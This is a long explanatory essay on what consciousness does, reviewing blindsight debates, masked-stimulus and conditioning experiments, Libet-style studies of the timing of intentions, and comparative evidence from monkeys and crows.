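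A high criterion could also explain why GY gave the answer he was supposed to avoid. He might have chosen the place with the stronger signal by default and switched only when he was confident that he saw the stripes. If he was rarely confident, he would rarely switch, and clearer stripes would lead him to the forbidden answer more reliably as long as the signal stayed below his criterion. Phillips adds that Persaud and Cowey's explanation is incomplete. GY chose his answers deliberately and without hurry. If unconscious information can guide such a choice, it is puzzling that it can't also guide the opposite one.

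Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that caution cannot explain all of GY's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers made the images on his good side fainter until he identified them no better than those on his blind side. He still reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers for both sides, so he doesn't seem to have been generally more cautious about his blind side. But on his blind side, his large bets were a poorer guide to whether he was right.

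Phillips thinks that equal scores can come from different experiences. A colour-blind driver may recognise a red traffic light as reliably as anyone else by noticing that the top lamp is lit. GY might likewise be using an unusual kind of experience that he does not call seeing. Michel and Lau object that this would explain his success only if the experience contained information about the feature he had to identify. For example, he could not work out whether stripes were horizontal or vertical from a vague sense that something had appeared. They also cite evidence that people with normal vision are not very good at applying different criteria to different parts of the visual field.

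Much of the remaining disagreement is about stationary images. GY's high criterion accounts for the whole difference between his reports and his forced choices when the images move, but when they are stationary, he is worse at saying whether anything is there than his forced choices predict, even after the researchers correct for his criterion. Phillips suggests that the criterion varies from moment to moment, which would make GY seem less sensitive than he is. Michel and Lau accept that it may vary, but suggest that GY cannot keep it steady because he has no conscious experience of the images.

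They also think the brain may have its own criterion, a level below which activity produces no experience. Neurons that respond to elephants, for example, occasionally fire when no elephant is present, without giving people faint experiences of elephants. If GY's visual signals usually fall below this level, a high criterion would explain his lack of experience rather than cast doubt on it. Phillips doubts that such a perceptual criterion exists, and thinks it is simpler to explain everything by one conscious signal and a person who is cautious about reporting it.

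Patients' reports suggest that people who are blind from brain damage can sometimes experience things on the blind side. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness* (Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues, 2025), all eight such patients tested reported at least a few visual experiences or other sensations there. Four did so on more than a tenth of trials. One of them felt movement without seeing anything, and another was confident about the colour of an image but not its shape. The other four each reported about 6 to 12 instances, some after they had moved their eyes. For most of the eight, changes in pupil size, blinking and tiny eye movements matched whether the patient was usually aware of the images. A separate case study, *Conscious vision in blindness*, describes a patient who consciously sees moving but not stationary things across a large blind area.

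Kronemer and colleagues still describe blindsight as controversial, and patients' occasional visual experiences do not show that they have such an experience every time they guess correctly. If Michel and Lau are right, people can make some visual judgements without visual experience, which bears on what experience is for. But if Phillips is right, GY was conscious of the images, so his guesses are not evidence of what people can do without consciousness.

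### Two steps with one number

Researchers can also look for a function of consciousness by making the task more complicated. Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, asked people to add two to a digit, or subtract two, and then say whether the result was larger or smaller than five. Someone who saw a 4 and had to add two would get 6 and answer "larger".

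Even when people could see the digit, they began comparing before they had finished adding, and at first they compared the original digit. They would initially treat the 4 as smaller than five, before the addition gave them a 6. When the digit was hidden, people could still do either step by itself better than chance, but could not do one after the other. Sackur and Dehaene concluded that combining steps depends on conscious control, as we would expect from global workspace theory.

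This is a plausible function, but a weak signal might produce the same pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has two possible results and a hidden digit leads to the right one 60 per cent of the time. The final answer is right if both steps go right or if two errors cancel out. If the errors are independent, the probability is:

(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52

An experiment that could easily detect the 60 per cent might miss the 52 per cent. The failure would be due to accumulated errors, not a lack of experience.

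Sklar et al. (2012) reported that people can do longer sums unconsciously, which would make Sackur and Dehaene's conclusion wrong. They used continuous flash suppression to hide sums such as "9 − 3 − 4", then showed people a number to read aloud. People read it slightly faster when it was the answer to a hidden subtraction, though not to a hidden addition. In other experiments, the researchers timed how long hidden phrases took to become visible. Phrases that made no sense appeared sooner, as though people had understood them before seeing them.

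Later work has weakened both findings. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann (2018), in *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, reanalysed the original data. The evidence was weaker when they allowed for differences between the numbers people read aloud as well as between people. A direct test did not support the claim that hidden subtractions had an effect and hidden additions did not. People normally respond faster to numbers close to one they have just processed, but the data did not show this. Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues (2018), in *The Importance of Awareness for Understanding Language*, could not reproduce the findings about phrases.

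Another problem with many studies of hidden stimuli is that researchers test everyone's awareness and exclude only those who score above chance. Some people who can see a little will score badly by luck and stay in the sample, so the remaining group will look completely unaware even though some of its members saw a little. Unconscious arithmetic may still be possible, but the present evidence is too weak to count against Sackur and Dehaene.

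### Learning without noticing

Learning is closer to the functions that biologists have proposed for consciousness. Psychologists have long studied it by repeatedly playing a tone just before a puff of air to the eye, until people start to blink when they hear the tone. In delay conditioning, the tone continues until the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, the tone stops first, so the brain has to link the two across a short silence.

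Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998), in *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems*, compared delay and trace conditioning in healthy volunteers and patients with amnesia. Everyone watched a silent film while two sounds played, only one of which predicted a puff of air to the eye. Afterwards they answered true-or-false questions about how the sounds and puffs were related. With delay conditioning, both groups learned to blink at the right sound, whether or not they had noticed the connection. With trace conditioning, only the healthy volunteers who had noticed the connection learned.

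Everyone in the experiment could hear the sounds and feel the puffs, but some people were unaware of how the two were related. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the sounds or the puffs had to feel like anything, even though it seems to give consciousness a precise function, connecting events across a gap in time. The finding is also one reason unlimited associative learning is attractive as a marker of consciousness.

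The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. People who paid more attention might have been more likely to notice the connection and learn the blink. The patients had damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas, which help the brain connect events across time and form memories that people can report. One mechanism might therefore separately produce the blink and the answers on the questionnaire.

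Peter Lovibond and colleagues (2011) did not find the difference between the two kinds of learning. In *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans*, they report that only people who had noticed the connection learned to tell the sounds apart, even when there was no gap. Psychologists still disagree about whether such delay conditioning can happen without awareness. If Lovibond and colleagues are right, awareness matters for more kinds of learning than Clark and Squire thought, not just for learning that bridges a gap.

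In other experiments, people had to learn from cues they could not see. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) flashed masked symbols at 20 volunteers, who then chose whether to take a gamble. One symbol meant that the gamble would win a pound, another that it would lose a pound, and a third that nothing would happen. The volunteers gradually came to gamble more often after the winning symbol than after the losing one. Brain scans linked this learning to the striatum, a region involved in learning about rewards.

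To check for awareness, the researchers had shown the volunteers pairs of masked symbols, one after the other, and asked whether the two matched. The volunteers did no better than chance. But the test also required them to remember the first symbol, so someone who sometimes glimpsed a symbol might still have failed.

Lina Skora and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*. They adapted the task and found evidence that people unaware of the symbols did not learn which choices paid. The disagreement leaves subliminal reward learning in doubt, so biologists should be cautious about assuming that an animal could learn everything from an unfelt signal that it learns from a felt one.

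It would be just as hasty to conclude that such learning needs conscious experience, because a hidden symbol gives the brain very little to learn from. A strong signal, such as one that might warn a lizard about wasps, could be much more effective even if it were unfelt.

### A weak signal or no experience?

This problem affects nearly all of these experiments, because making a word easier to see usually also strengthens its effects throughout the brain. In one brain-scanning study, which Dehaene described in slides on the Collège de France website, people were shown words for 29 milliseconds, with or without masks to hide them. Visible words produced more activity in a visual area involved in reading and also activated a network across the front and upper back of the brain. So if people do a task better with visible words, the stronger signal might be responsible, and the experience of seeing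 the word might merely accompany it.

Researchers can try to remove the difference by matching performance. In *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight*, Persaud, Davidson and colleagues did this in the experiment in which GY reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on one side and 3 per cent on the other. They asked whether the brain activity that goes with awareness reflects only a stronger signal or better performance, and concluded that it reflects more than better performance.

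If researchers match the two sides so that GY identifies images equally well on both, awareness cannot have made him better at identifying them in that experiment, so any benefit has to show up in another task. GY's bets may show such a benefit, since they tracked his accuracy better on his good side. Perhaps visual awareness helps people judge how far to trust their own perceptions. But his two sides also differ in which parts of the visual system still work, so his judgement of his accuracy might depend on the undamaged cortex rather than on awareness.

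### What reports measure

Experimenters can find out what people are aware of only from what those people say or do. If someone says "I saw it", the information was available for report, which makes it access conscious in Block's sense. Researchers usually assume that it was phenomenally conscious too. But someone might experience a word briefly and be unable to report it. The experimenters would then count the word as unseen and mistake experience without access for unconscious perception.

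Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that researchers are too quick to assume that unconscious perception exists. They should instead start by supposing that all perception is conscious, he argues, and give this up only if the evidence requires it. On that view, experiments with masked words compare clear experiences with faint ones. We could still learn from them that clearer experiences help, but not what a brain can do without any experience.

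Better measures of awareness would not count against epiphenomenalism. Even if people could add two to a digit and compare the result with five only when they saw the digit, an epiphenomenalist would attribute this ability to the brain activity that accompanies seeing it. Someone who thinks the experience is that brain activity would attribute the ability to the experience, but the two would agree about every measurement.

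The experiments can still count against particular proposals. If people learned the reward task with symbols they definitely did not experience, that would show that such learning does not always require experience of the cue. The experiments can also help identify which brain processes make a difference when people become aware of something, and an identity theorist would look for the function of consciousness in those processes.

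### Useful but not essential

Joshua Shepherd and Tim Bayne think that researchers have concentrated too much on what people *cannot* do without consciousness. In *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, they reject an inference researchers often make, that if an experiment shows people can do something without awareness, it is not a function of consciousness. We can often tell how a person feels from their voice, but seeing their face also helps, and in some situations it lets us tell faster and more precisely. Consciousness might similarly help with things people can also do unconsciously.

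Something can also be necessary for a result without explaining much of it. A car may need a working starter to reach 180 miles an hour, but its engine and body shape explain far more of its speed. Similarly, people might need to be conscious to do a task even if consciousness contributed little to how they did it.

Shepherd and Bayne propose a "capacity-based" approach. Researchers would start with a particular ability, such as detecting faces or remembering where something was, and ask how some aspect of consciousness affects it. Consciousness might make the ability possible, improve it, interfere with it or make no difference. The answer might vary with the situation and with the kind of experience, such as a visual experience, a pain or a mood.

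In a 2021 experiment, Timo Stein and Marius Peelen showed people visually masked faces, some upright and some upside down, for 8 to 33 milliseconds. At 8 milliseconds, people could not tell which way up a face was, but they were still better at noticing and locating upright faces than upside-down ones. Stein and Peelen inferred that unconscious processes contribute to this advantage.

Shepherd and Bayne are more interested in the results when faces were shown for longer. People became more accurate as they became more aware of the faces, but the advantage for upright faces was small at 8 milliseconds, largest at intermediate times and small again at 33 milliseconds. Conscious and unconscious processes might work together to detect faces, with the balance changing as the faces become clearer. Researchers could investigate this by varying how much information the faces provide and seeing whether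 the pattern shifts. They would miss this pattern if they asked only whether people can detect a face without awareness.

Asking what consciousness improves also fits the study of evolution, because natural selection can favour a trait that only improves an ability. But practical difficulties remain. A face that stays on the screen longer gives people both more awareness and a stronger signal, so the pattern in Stein and Peelen's data could depend on the signal alone. Shepherd and Bayne acknowledge that their approach is no better than others at detecting when someone is conscious of something.

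They also warn against generalising, because consciousness may have different effects in brains that work differently, just as petrol from the same can has different effects in different vehicles. An experiment in which students fail to avoid a masked word may reveal something about conscious vision in people, but it is weak evidence about what a feeling of pain does for a lizard.

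## What the timing of conscious intentions shows

People usually assume that they raise a hand because they have just decided to. Researchers can test part of this assumption by comparing when the decision becomes conscious with when the brain begins to prepare the movement. If the preparation comes first, the conscious decision did not start it, because a cause cannot come after its effect. Some psychologists have gone further and doubted that conscious intentions cause behaviour at all.

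### Libet's clock

Before people move of their own accord, electrical activity over the top of the head slowly builds up, often for a second or more. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered this build-up in the 1960s and named it the readiness potential. It is hard to see in a single recording, so researchers average dozens of recordings, lined up at the moment of movement. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet wondered whether the wish to move appears as early as the readiness potential.

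*Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) describes an experiment in which students watched a spot of light go round a dial every 2.56 seconds. Once the spot had completed a turn, the students abruptly bent the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it, without planning when. They then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes recorded their brain activity and when the arm muscle became active. Each series consisted of 40 movements.

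Six students took part, and five provided enough usable data. In series where the students said they had planned none of the movements, the readiness potential began on average 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The students reported that they first wanted to move only 192 milliseconds before the muscle became active, so the brain activity began about 340 milliseconds before the reported wish to move. In series where they had planned some of the movements, it began about 800 milliseconds before the reported wish.

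To test how accurately people could use the clock, Libet and colleagues also gave the students faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable times. The students judged the pulses to come about 50 milliseconds too early on average. If they made the same error about their urges, they felt them about 150 milliseconds before moving, which makes the gap between the start of the brain activity and the urge longer.

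Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a spontaneous movement before the person is aware of any decision to make it. But they left two roles for consciousness. People might consciously decide on an action after thinking it over, which the experiment did not test. They might also cancel a movement after becoming aware of the urge, and some students in the experiment said they had done so. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), Libet made this veto the main way consciousness could control actions it does not start.

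### How firm are the intervals?

Libet's famous result came from only five students. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined 43 studies with 804 participants, but only six of the studies, with a total of 53 participants, had measured the crucial interval between brain activity and intention.

| | Libet and colleagues | Braun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
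| Brain activity begins | 535 ms before movement (unplanned series) | 698 ms before movement |
| Person wants to move | 204 ms before movement (all series) | 122 ms before movement |
| Person is aware of moving | 86 ms before movement | 13 ms after movement |
| Brain activity's lead over intention | 343 ms (unplanned series) | 479 ms |

(In the second column, the lead is not simply the difference between the first two rows because different sets of studies contributed to each average.)

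The order of events therefore seems fairly secure, but the size of the gap is less certain. Braun and colleagues put the average gap between 344 and 614 milliseconds, and estimate that the true gap in a new study could be anywhere from 116 to 842 milliseconds.

The moment of intention may also depend on how researchers ask about it. People who answered with a mouse or keyboard placed the intention 131 milliseconds before the movement, while people who answered aloud placed it only 56 milliseconds before. In two other sets of experiments that Braun and colleagues describe, people who first practised reporting when they moved then dated their intentions earlier than their movements, as Libet's students did. People who started by reporting their intentions gave about the same time for both. Perhaps the first group had learned that the two questions were supposed to have different answers.

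William Banks and Eve Isham (2009) found a more worrying effect when they played a beep between 5 and 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button, which made the press seem to happen later than it did. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided to press. Since the beep came after the decision, people must have worked out the time of the decision partly from when they seemed to have acted. An error of this size is too small to close a gap of 479 milliseconds, but large enough to matter when judging whether an urge left time for a veto.

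### Predicting a choice from a scan

The students in Libet's experiment chose only when to move. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008), participants also chose what to do. They lay in a brain scanner and watched letters that changed every half-second. When they felt the urge, they chose a left or right button and pressed it at once. They then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they made their decision. By their reports, they usually decided within a second of the press.

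A computer program learned which patterns of brain activity preceded each choice. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, contained information about the choice seven seconds before people were aware of making it. Scanners of this kind detect changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity, so Soon and colleagues estimated that the real lead was up to ten seconds. Mistakes in reading a clock could not explain a gap that long.

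The predictions were not very accurate, however. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* gives their accuracy as 55 to 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People may have had only a slight leaning towards one button several seconds in advance. Or they may have already settled on one, and the scanner detected this poorly because each point in a scan combines the activity of a very large number of neurons.

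The program might also have been picking up traces of the previous choice. People who try to choose at random tend to switch too often, so their last choice helps to predict the next. *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) argues against this explanation. Even if the signals do concern the coming choice, they may not determine it. In a 2008 press release on the German news service idw, the researchers said they still needed to find out whether people could reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared.

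### A build-up that averaging creates

The readiness potential may not be the sign of a decision either. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, suggest that activity in the brain's movement areas is always rising and falling at random, and that a person who has no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another moves when it happens to reach a threshold. In their model, activity changes from one instant to the next as follows:

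change in activity = (push − leak × activity) × time step + random noise

The push is a weak, constant tendency to move that comes from having agreed to do the task. The leak makes activity drain away faster the higher it gets. Suppose the push is 0.1 per second and the leak is 0.5. Without noise, activity would settle at 0.2, where the two balance. If the threshold is 0.3, activity can cross it only through a chance run of upward noise.

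Suppose researchers record many such movements, align the recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Activity was near the threshold just before every movement, because otherwise the movement would not have happened. Earlier, it could have been at any level, so the average is lower. The average therefore rises smoothly before the movement, which looks like preparation. Averaging the water level in a choppy harbour over the seconds before each splash over the wall would show the same rise, even though nothing had been preparing a splash.

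Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting people with sounds at unpredictable times and asking them to press a button as fast as they could. If activity drifts up and down all the time, the fastest responses should come when it is already high. As predicted, a slow build-up preceded the fast responses and began well before the sound, although people could not have been preparing for it.

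Libet and colleagues had considered a model of this kind in 1983. They argued that something would still have to set the random process moving towards the threshold when the readiness potential began, so the brain would still start the act unconsciously. Schurger's model does not need such an event, because the fluctuations are always there. In his model, people commit to moving when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is close to when they report wanting to move. But the fluctuations, which nobody is conscious of, still help to determine when someone moves.

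A recent experiment supports the view that the brain commits to a movement late. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, showed 15 people a slideshow of nature photographs. In some trials they pressed a button when they wanted the next picture, and in others the picture changed by itself after a similar wait. On average, brain activity began to build up roughly half a second to a second before a press, depending on how the researchers measured it. But a computer program could reliably tell trials that would end in a press from the others only about a tenth of a second before the picture changed.

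Earlier studies had seemed to predict movements much further in advance. In one, researchers recorded individual neurons in patients and predicted decisions with more than 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patients were aware of them. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues object that such studies compared the moments before a movement with an earlier part of the same recording. Signals that drift slowly will differ between two times whether or not a movement follows, and the same method appeared to find early predictions in simulated noise.

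However, the case for a late commitment depends on the study not finding an earlier difference. Its reviewers pointed out that 15 participants might be too few to reveal a subtle one, and there were hints of one in the data. The study also measured when a movement becomes predictable, not when anyone intended it.

People may begin intending to move earlier than their reports from Libet's clock indicate. Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett (2008) played tones at random times and asked people to cancel a movement if they were already thinking about it when a tone sounded. From the times at which tones prevented movements, they estimated that people began thinking about moving 1.42 seconds beforehand, much earlier than people usually report using a clock. However, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), who interrupted people to ask about their intentions, conclude in *Probing for intentions* that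 the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move.

### Choices that matter

It makes sense to let random fluctuations decide when to bend a finger, because the timing doesn't matter. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Uri Maoz and colleagues compared choices of this kind with choices that had consequences. They showed people the names of two charities and asked them to press a button for one. In some trials, the chosen charity might receive $1,000 and the other nothing. In the rest, each might receive $500 whichever button people pressed.

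The usual readiness potential came before the press when the choice made no difference, but there was no sign of one when the choice mattered. This fits Schurger's model, since people who care about the outcome will presumably decide by comparing the charities. It also means we cannot assume that Libet's findings apply to decisions about money, work or marriage.

In the experiment, the weighty decisions lacked the signal that had seemed to show that the brain begins an action before the person decides on it. This does not show that consciousness started those decisions, because other brain activity certainly preceded them, and some of it may have been unconscious.

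### The last moment to stop

In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a game to study the question of a veto. People won points for pressing a foot pedal while a light was green, but lost points for pressing it after the light turned red. A computer monitored their brain activity and was programmed to turn the light red when it detected a readiness potential.

People could often stop even after the readiness potential had begun, but they could not keep their leg from moving if the light changed less than about 200 milliseconds before the movement was due to start. A member of the research group later told the Neurophilosophy of Free Will Consortium that they had changed their mind, partly because of this finding, about whether signals like the readiness potential show that the brain has already decided.

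The finding may not rule out Libet's veto. Braun and colleagues estimate that people become aware of wanting to move only 122 milliseconds before they move, which is too late to stop for a red light. But the 200-millisecond limit includes the time it takes to see the light and react to it. Someone who changes their mind doesn't have to see a light first, so they might need less time to stop.

Such a veto might itself begin unconsciously. Libet suggested in 1999 that it need not, but it is hard to see why the brain would unconsciously prepare the decision to move and not the decision to stop. The game cannot settle this, because the light gave players their reason to stop.

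### The feeling of having meant to

In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), the psychologist Daniel Wegner argues that people infer that their intentions cause their actions, rather than perceiving this directly. They feel that they willed an action if they thought of it just beforehand, the thought matches what happened, and nothing else seems to have caused the action. In his view, unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action.

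In an experiment with Thalia Wheatley (1999), Wegner sat each participant at a computer with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The two rested their fingers on the same board and used it to move a cursor around a picture of small objects, stopping every half-minute or so. Participants then rated how much they had intended each stop. In some trials the partner forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan, and the participant heard the word "swan" through headphones. Participants rated these forced stops as more intended when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after.

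So a well-timed thought can make people feel more responsible for something that another person did. But even if people sometimes wrongly infer from the timing that their thought caused an action, that inference may usually be right. People who infer fire from smoke are occasionally fooled by a smoke machine, but fires still cause smoke. Wegner and Wheatley arranged for the thought and the movement to have separate causes, but that does not show that a person's thought and movement have separate causes when they reach for a glass.

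Wegner's argument also concerns the feeling of having caused an action, which is different from the intention to perform it. The feeling could be an inference that people make afterwards even if the intention did help to produce the action. A feeling that comes too late to affect one action might still affect the next. For example, someone who feels responsible for breaking a glass might be more careful with its replacement.

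### What a late intention can still do

If Libet was right that the brain begins to prepare a movement before the person wants to make it, then wanting to move did not start the preparation, but it may still have had an effect. The fifth domino in a row does not start the others falling, but the sixth would not fall without it. If Schurger's model is right, the conscious urge may come at about the point where the brain commits to moving, and might be part of that commitment.

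Conscious states could also have had effects much earlier. Libet's students listened to the instructions, understood them and agreed to bend their wrists whenever they felt the urge. Had they not done so, they would presumably never have felt those urges. Libet's measurements began only a second or two before each movement, so they cannot show what these earlier conscious thoughts did.

The students also reported their urges. Their awareness of those urges came late, but it may still have affected what they said. Halligan and Oakley's claim that people become aware only of the results of their decisions leaves the same possibility open. Ukachoke likewise notes that studies of the timing of intentions do not directly address whether consciousness has effects.

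The opposite result would not have refuted epiphenomenalism either. If people had reported wanting to move a second before any readiness potential, undetected brain activity could still have caused both the wish and the movement. Kim's exclusion argument applies no matter how early the intention occurs.

In *Consciousness as a Memory System* (2022), Andrew Budson, Kenneth Richman and Elizabeth Kensinger argue that people perceive, decide and act unconsciously, and then consciously remember doing so about half a second later. On this view, consciousness evolved as part of memory. It need not start anything to be useful, because it lets the brain recombine past events flexibly, imagine what might happen and plan for it.

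A half-second delay means that a tennis player cannot consciously control the return of a fast serve, but many actions last longer than that. Someone carrying a full cup across a room may start walking without a conscious decision, then notice the tea nearing the rim and slow down. Consciousness could adjust the walk even though it did not start it. Lacalli proposes a similar role for remembered fear, which slows an animal on its way to food.

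This account would make Libet's reported times harder to interpret. If people become conscious of an urge only half a second after it arises in the brain, they may experience it after a quick movement is over but remember it as coming just before. *Decoding time from space* describes Libet's similar idea that people feel a touch about half a second after it happens but experience it as having happened at once. If people become conscious of urges this late, they would have no time to consciously veto a quick movement, though they could still consciously change a slow one.

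The proposal fits the timing experiments, but so do several other accounts, so the experiments give it little support in particular. It also does not answer Velmans' question, because a brain might slow the legs before the tea spills without any conscious experience. Even if people made such corrections only when they were aware of what was going wrong, a stronger signal in the brain might explain both the awareness and the correction, as in the experiments with hidden words.

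## What comparisons between species show

The experiments with hidden words and Libet's clock involved only people. If biologists knew which other animals were conscious, they could look for something that all the conscious ones can do and the rest can't.

The number of times consciousness evolved would matter more than the number of conscious species. All mammals have hair and three small bones in each middle ear because their common ancestor had both, so finding the two together in many species doesn't show that the hair helps the bones to work.

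A link between two traits is more convincing if the traits evolved together in separate lineages. *How to Live in the Moment* (de Weerd and Dung, 2025) explains how the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews apply this idea to consciousness. Suppose the last common ancestor of two conscious species was not conscious, so that consciousness evolved at least twice. If consciousness has the same function in both species, that is tentative evidence that it always has that function, and finding the same function in more lineages would strengthen the evidence.

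Animals can't describe their experiences, so researchers have to look for behaviour or brain activity that goes with awareness in people.

### Looking away from a star

In Debner and Jacoby's experiment, people who barely glimpsed a word tended to say it even when they were trying not to. Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, looked for a similar pattern in rhesus monkeys. They first gave 36 people a game with two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. People who could see the star soon learned to choose the opposite chest. When a mask covered the star after 17 or 33 milliseconds, people reported seeing no star and chose the wrong chest more often than by chance.

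The monkeys also learned the rule when the star was easy to see. When it was masked, they chose correctly only 43.5 per cent of the time, modestly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and did not improve over hundreds of trials. If the masked star drew them to the wrong chest on some trials and they guessed on the rest, it drew them there on only about 13 per cent of trials, since guessing on the other 87 per cent would make 43.5 per cent of all choices correct.

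The full paper, *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys*, reports seven experiments in people and monkeys and concludes that monkeys have both non-conscious vision and something like human visual awareness. The psychologist Robert Hampton (2021), in a commentary subtitled *Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?*, is not convinced. Ben-Haim and colleagues call their result a double dissociation, which psychologists often treat as the best evidence for two separate systems. Hampton replies that a double dissociation requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two measures. He points out that this study varied only how long the star was shown and measured performance on one kind of task. A single visual system might respond differently to weak and strong signals.

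Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, thinks the argument is circular. The researchers treat the task as a test of awareness because people who pass it say they saw the star. But this assumes that an animal that responds like a person also has experiences like a person's, which is what the researchers wanted to find out. A clear star might enter a monkey's working memory and override its reflex without the monkey experiencing anything.

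Hampton thinks that more such parallels will not help until someone has a theory of what consciousness does. Perhaps animals need it to override automatic responses. But people can learn grammar and complicated movements without consciousness, so it is odd that they should need it to look away from a star.

### Monkeys with blindsight

Humphrey's monkey Helen learned to get around without her primary visual cortex, but her behaviour didn't show whether she had any visual experience. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes a way to test this that Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published in 1995. Their macaques had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. In one task, a light flashed in a corner of a touchscreen and the monkeys had to touch that corner. They were right more than 90 per cent of the time, even on the blind side. In another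 task, the monkeys had to touch a white square whenever there was no flash. After a flash on the blind side, they touched the white square, as if nothing had appeared.

The philosophers Mole and Kelly objected that the monkeys might have seen the flashes consciously in one task and missed them in the other. The second task was harder because the monkeys had to remember what to do when there was no flash, and this might have narrowed their attention. Allen-Hermanson doubts this explanation, partly because damage to the visual cortex is unlikely to cause a memory problem, but agrees that the experiments do not rule it out. He proposes using the same stimulus for both tasks.

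Yoshida and Isa (2015) tested two macaques in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*. The monkeys moved their eyes to a target in one of two places. Some blocks of trials always had a target. Others included many trials without one, in which the monkeys had to keep their eyes still.

Results from the first kind of block predict those from the second. A monkey that detects the target on a proportion *p* of trials and guesses on the rest will be right on *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 of all trials. Monkey T was right 93.8 per cent of the time on its blind side, so it should have detected about 87.6 per cent of the targets there.

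| Target | Monkey | Correct when there was always a target | Expected when there might be none | Actual when there might be none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind side | T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Blind side | A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Faint, on the good side | T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Faint, on the good side | A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

(The last two columns give the percentage of targets that the monkeys looked at correctly.)

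The monkeys did much worse than expected with targets on the blind side but not with faint targets on the good side, so a weak signal alone does not explain the result. Caution, which is Phillips's explanation for much of GY's blindsight, does not explain it either. The monkeys were, if anything, too ready to respond on the blind side, although this bias was statistically clear only in monkey T. The difference remained when Yoshida and Isa corrected for bias.

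This is better evidence than Cowey and Stoerig had, but it still isn't a report of experience. Yoshida and Isa point out that a person who says "yes" is describing what they are aware of, whereas the monkeys were trying to get juice.

In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, monkeys searched a screen with their eyes for a hidden area, and a visual cue associated with reward appeared when they found it. They learned the location even when the cue appeared on their blind side, but they kept searching after it appeared there and stopped when it appeared on their good side. If they did not experience the cue on the blind side, monkeys can learn from some reward signals without experiencing them. Awareness might instead help an animal judge whether it has found what it was looking for, much as GY's bets were a better guide to his accuracy on his good side. But signals from the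 blind side also take a different route through the brain, and that difference, rather than a lack of awareness, might make the monkeys less sure.

People and macaques inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor, so they do not count as separate lineages. Birds might.

### What the crows reported

Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, recorded from neurons in two carrion crows while the birds reported whether they had seen a grey square. Güntürkün (2021) describes the experiment in *The conscious crow*. The square appeared on half the trials and was sometimes so dim that the crows detected it only about half the time. After a delay of 2.5 seconds, a red or blue signal appeared. The crows had to respond to red and not to blue if there had been a square, and do the reverse if there had not. They could not prepare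 a movement during the delay because they did not yet know which colour would appear.

The researchers recorded 488 neurons in a part of the forebrain that works somewhat like the human prefrontal cortex, and 262 were related to the task. Some fired when the square appeared, at a strength that depended on its brightness. Others fired mainly during the delay, and their activity predicted the crow's answer, even when the crow wrongly reported a square. Nieder and colleagues call this activity a marker of consciousness because similar activity accompanies reports of seeing in primates.

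Gutfreund objects that the crows reported a decision about whether there had been a square, rather than an experience of it. If the same dim square sometimes leads to "yes" and sometimes to "no", something in the brain must differ between the two cases, whether or not the bird feels anything. Researchers have found similar neurons in other species without concluding that they had found consciousness. This objection seems right. The neurons show that crows can hold a perceptual judgement in mind and use it flexibly, which is closer to access consciousness than to experience.

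*Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) reviews other evidence from birds. When pigeons are shown flashing lights that seem to move either up and down or from side to side, they switch between the two interpretations, as people do with ambiguous pictures. But many animals do this, including some insects, so either consciousness is very widespread or such switching is a poor sign of it. The area of the crow brain that Nieder and colleagues recorded from lacks the layers of a mammal's cortex but has similar connections to the rest of the brain. If crows are conscious, this suggests that the connections matter more for consciousness than the layers.

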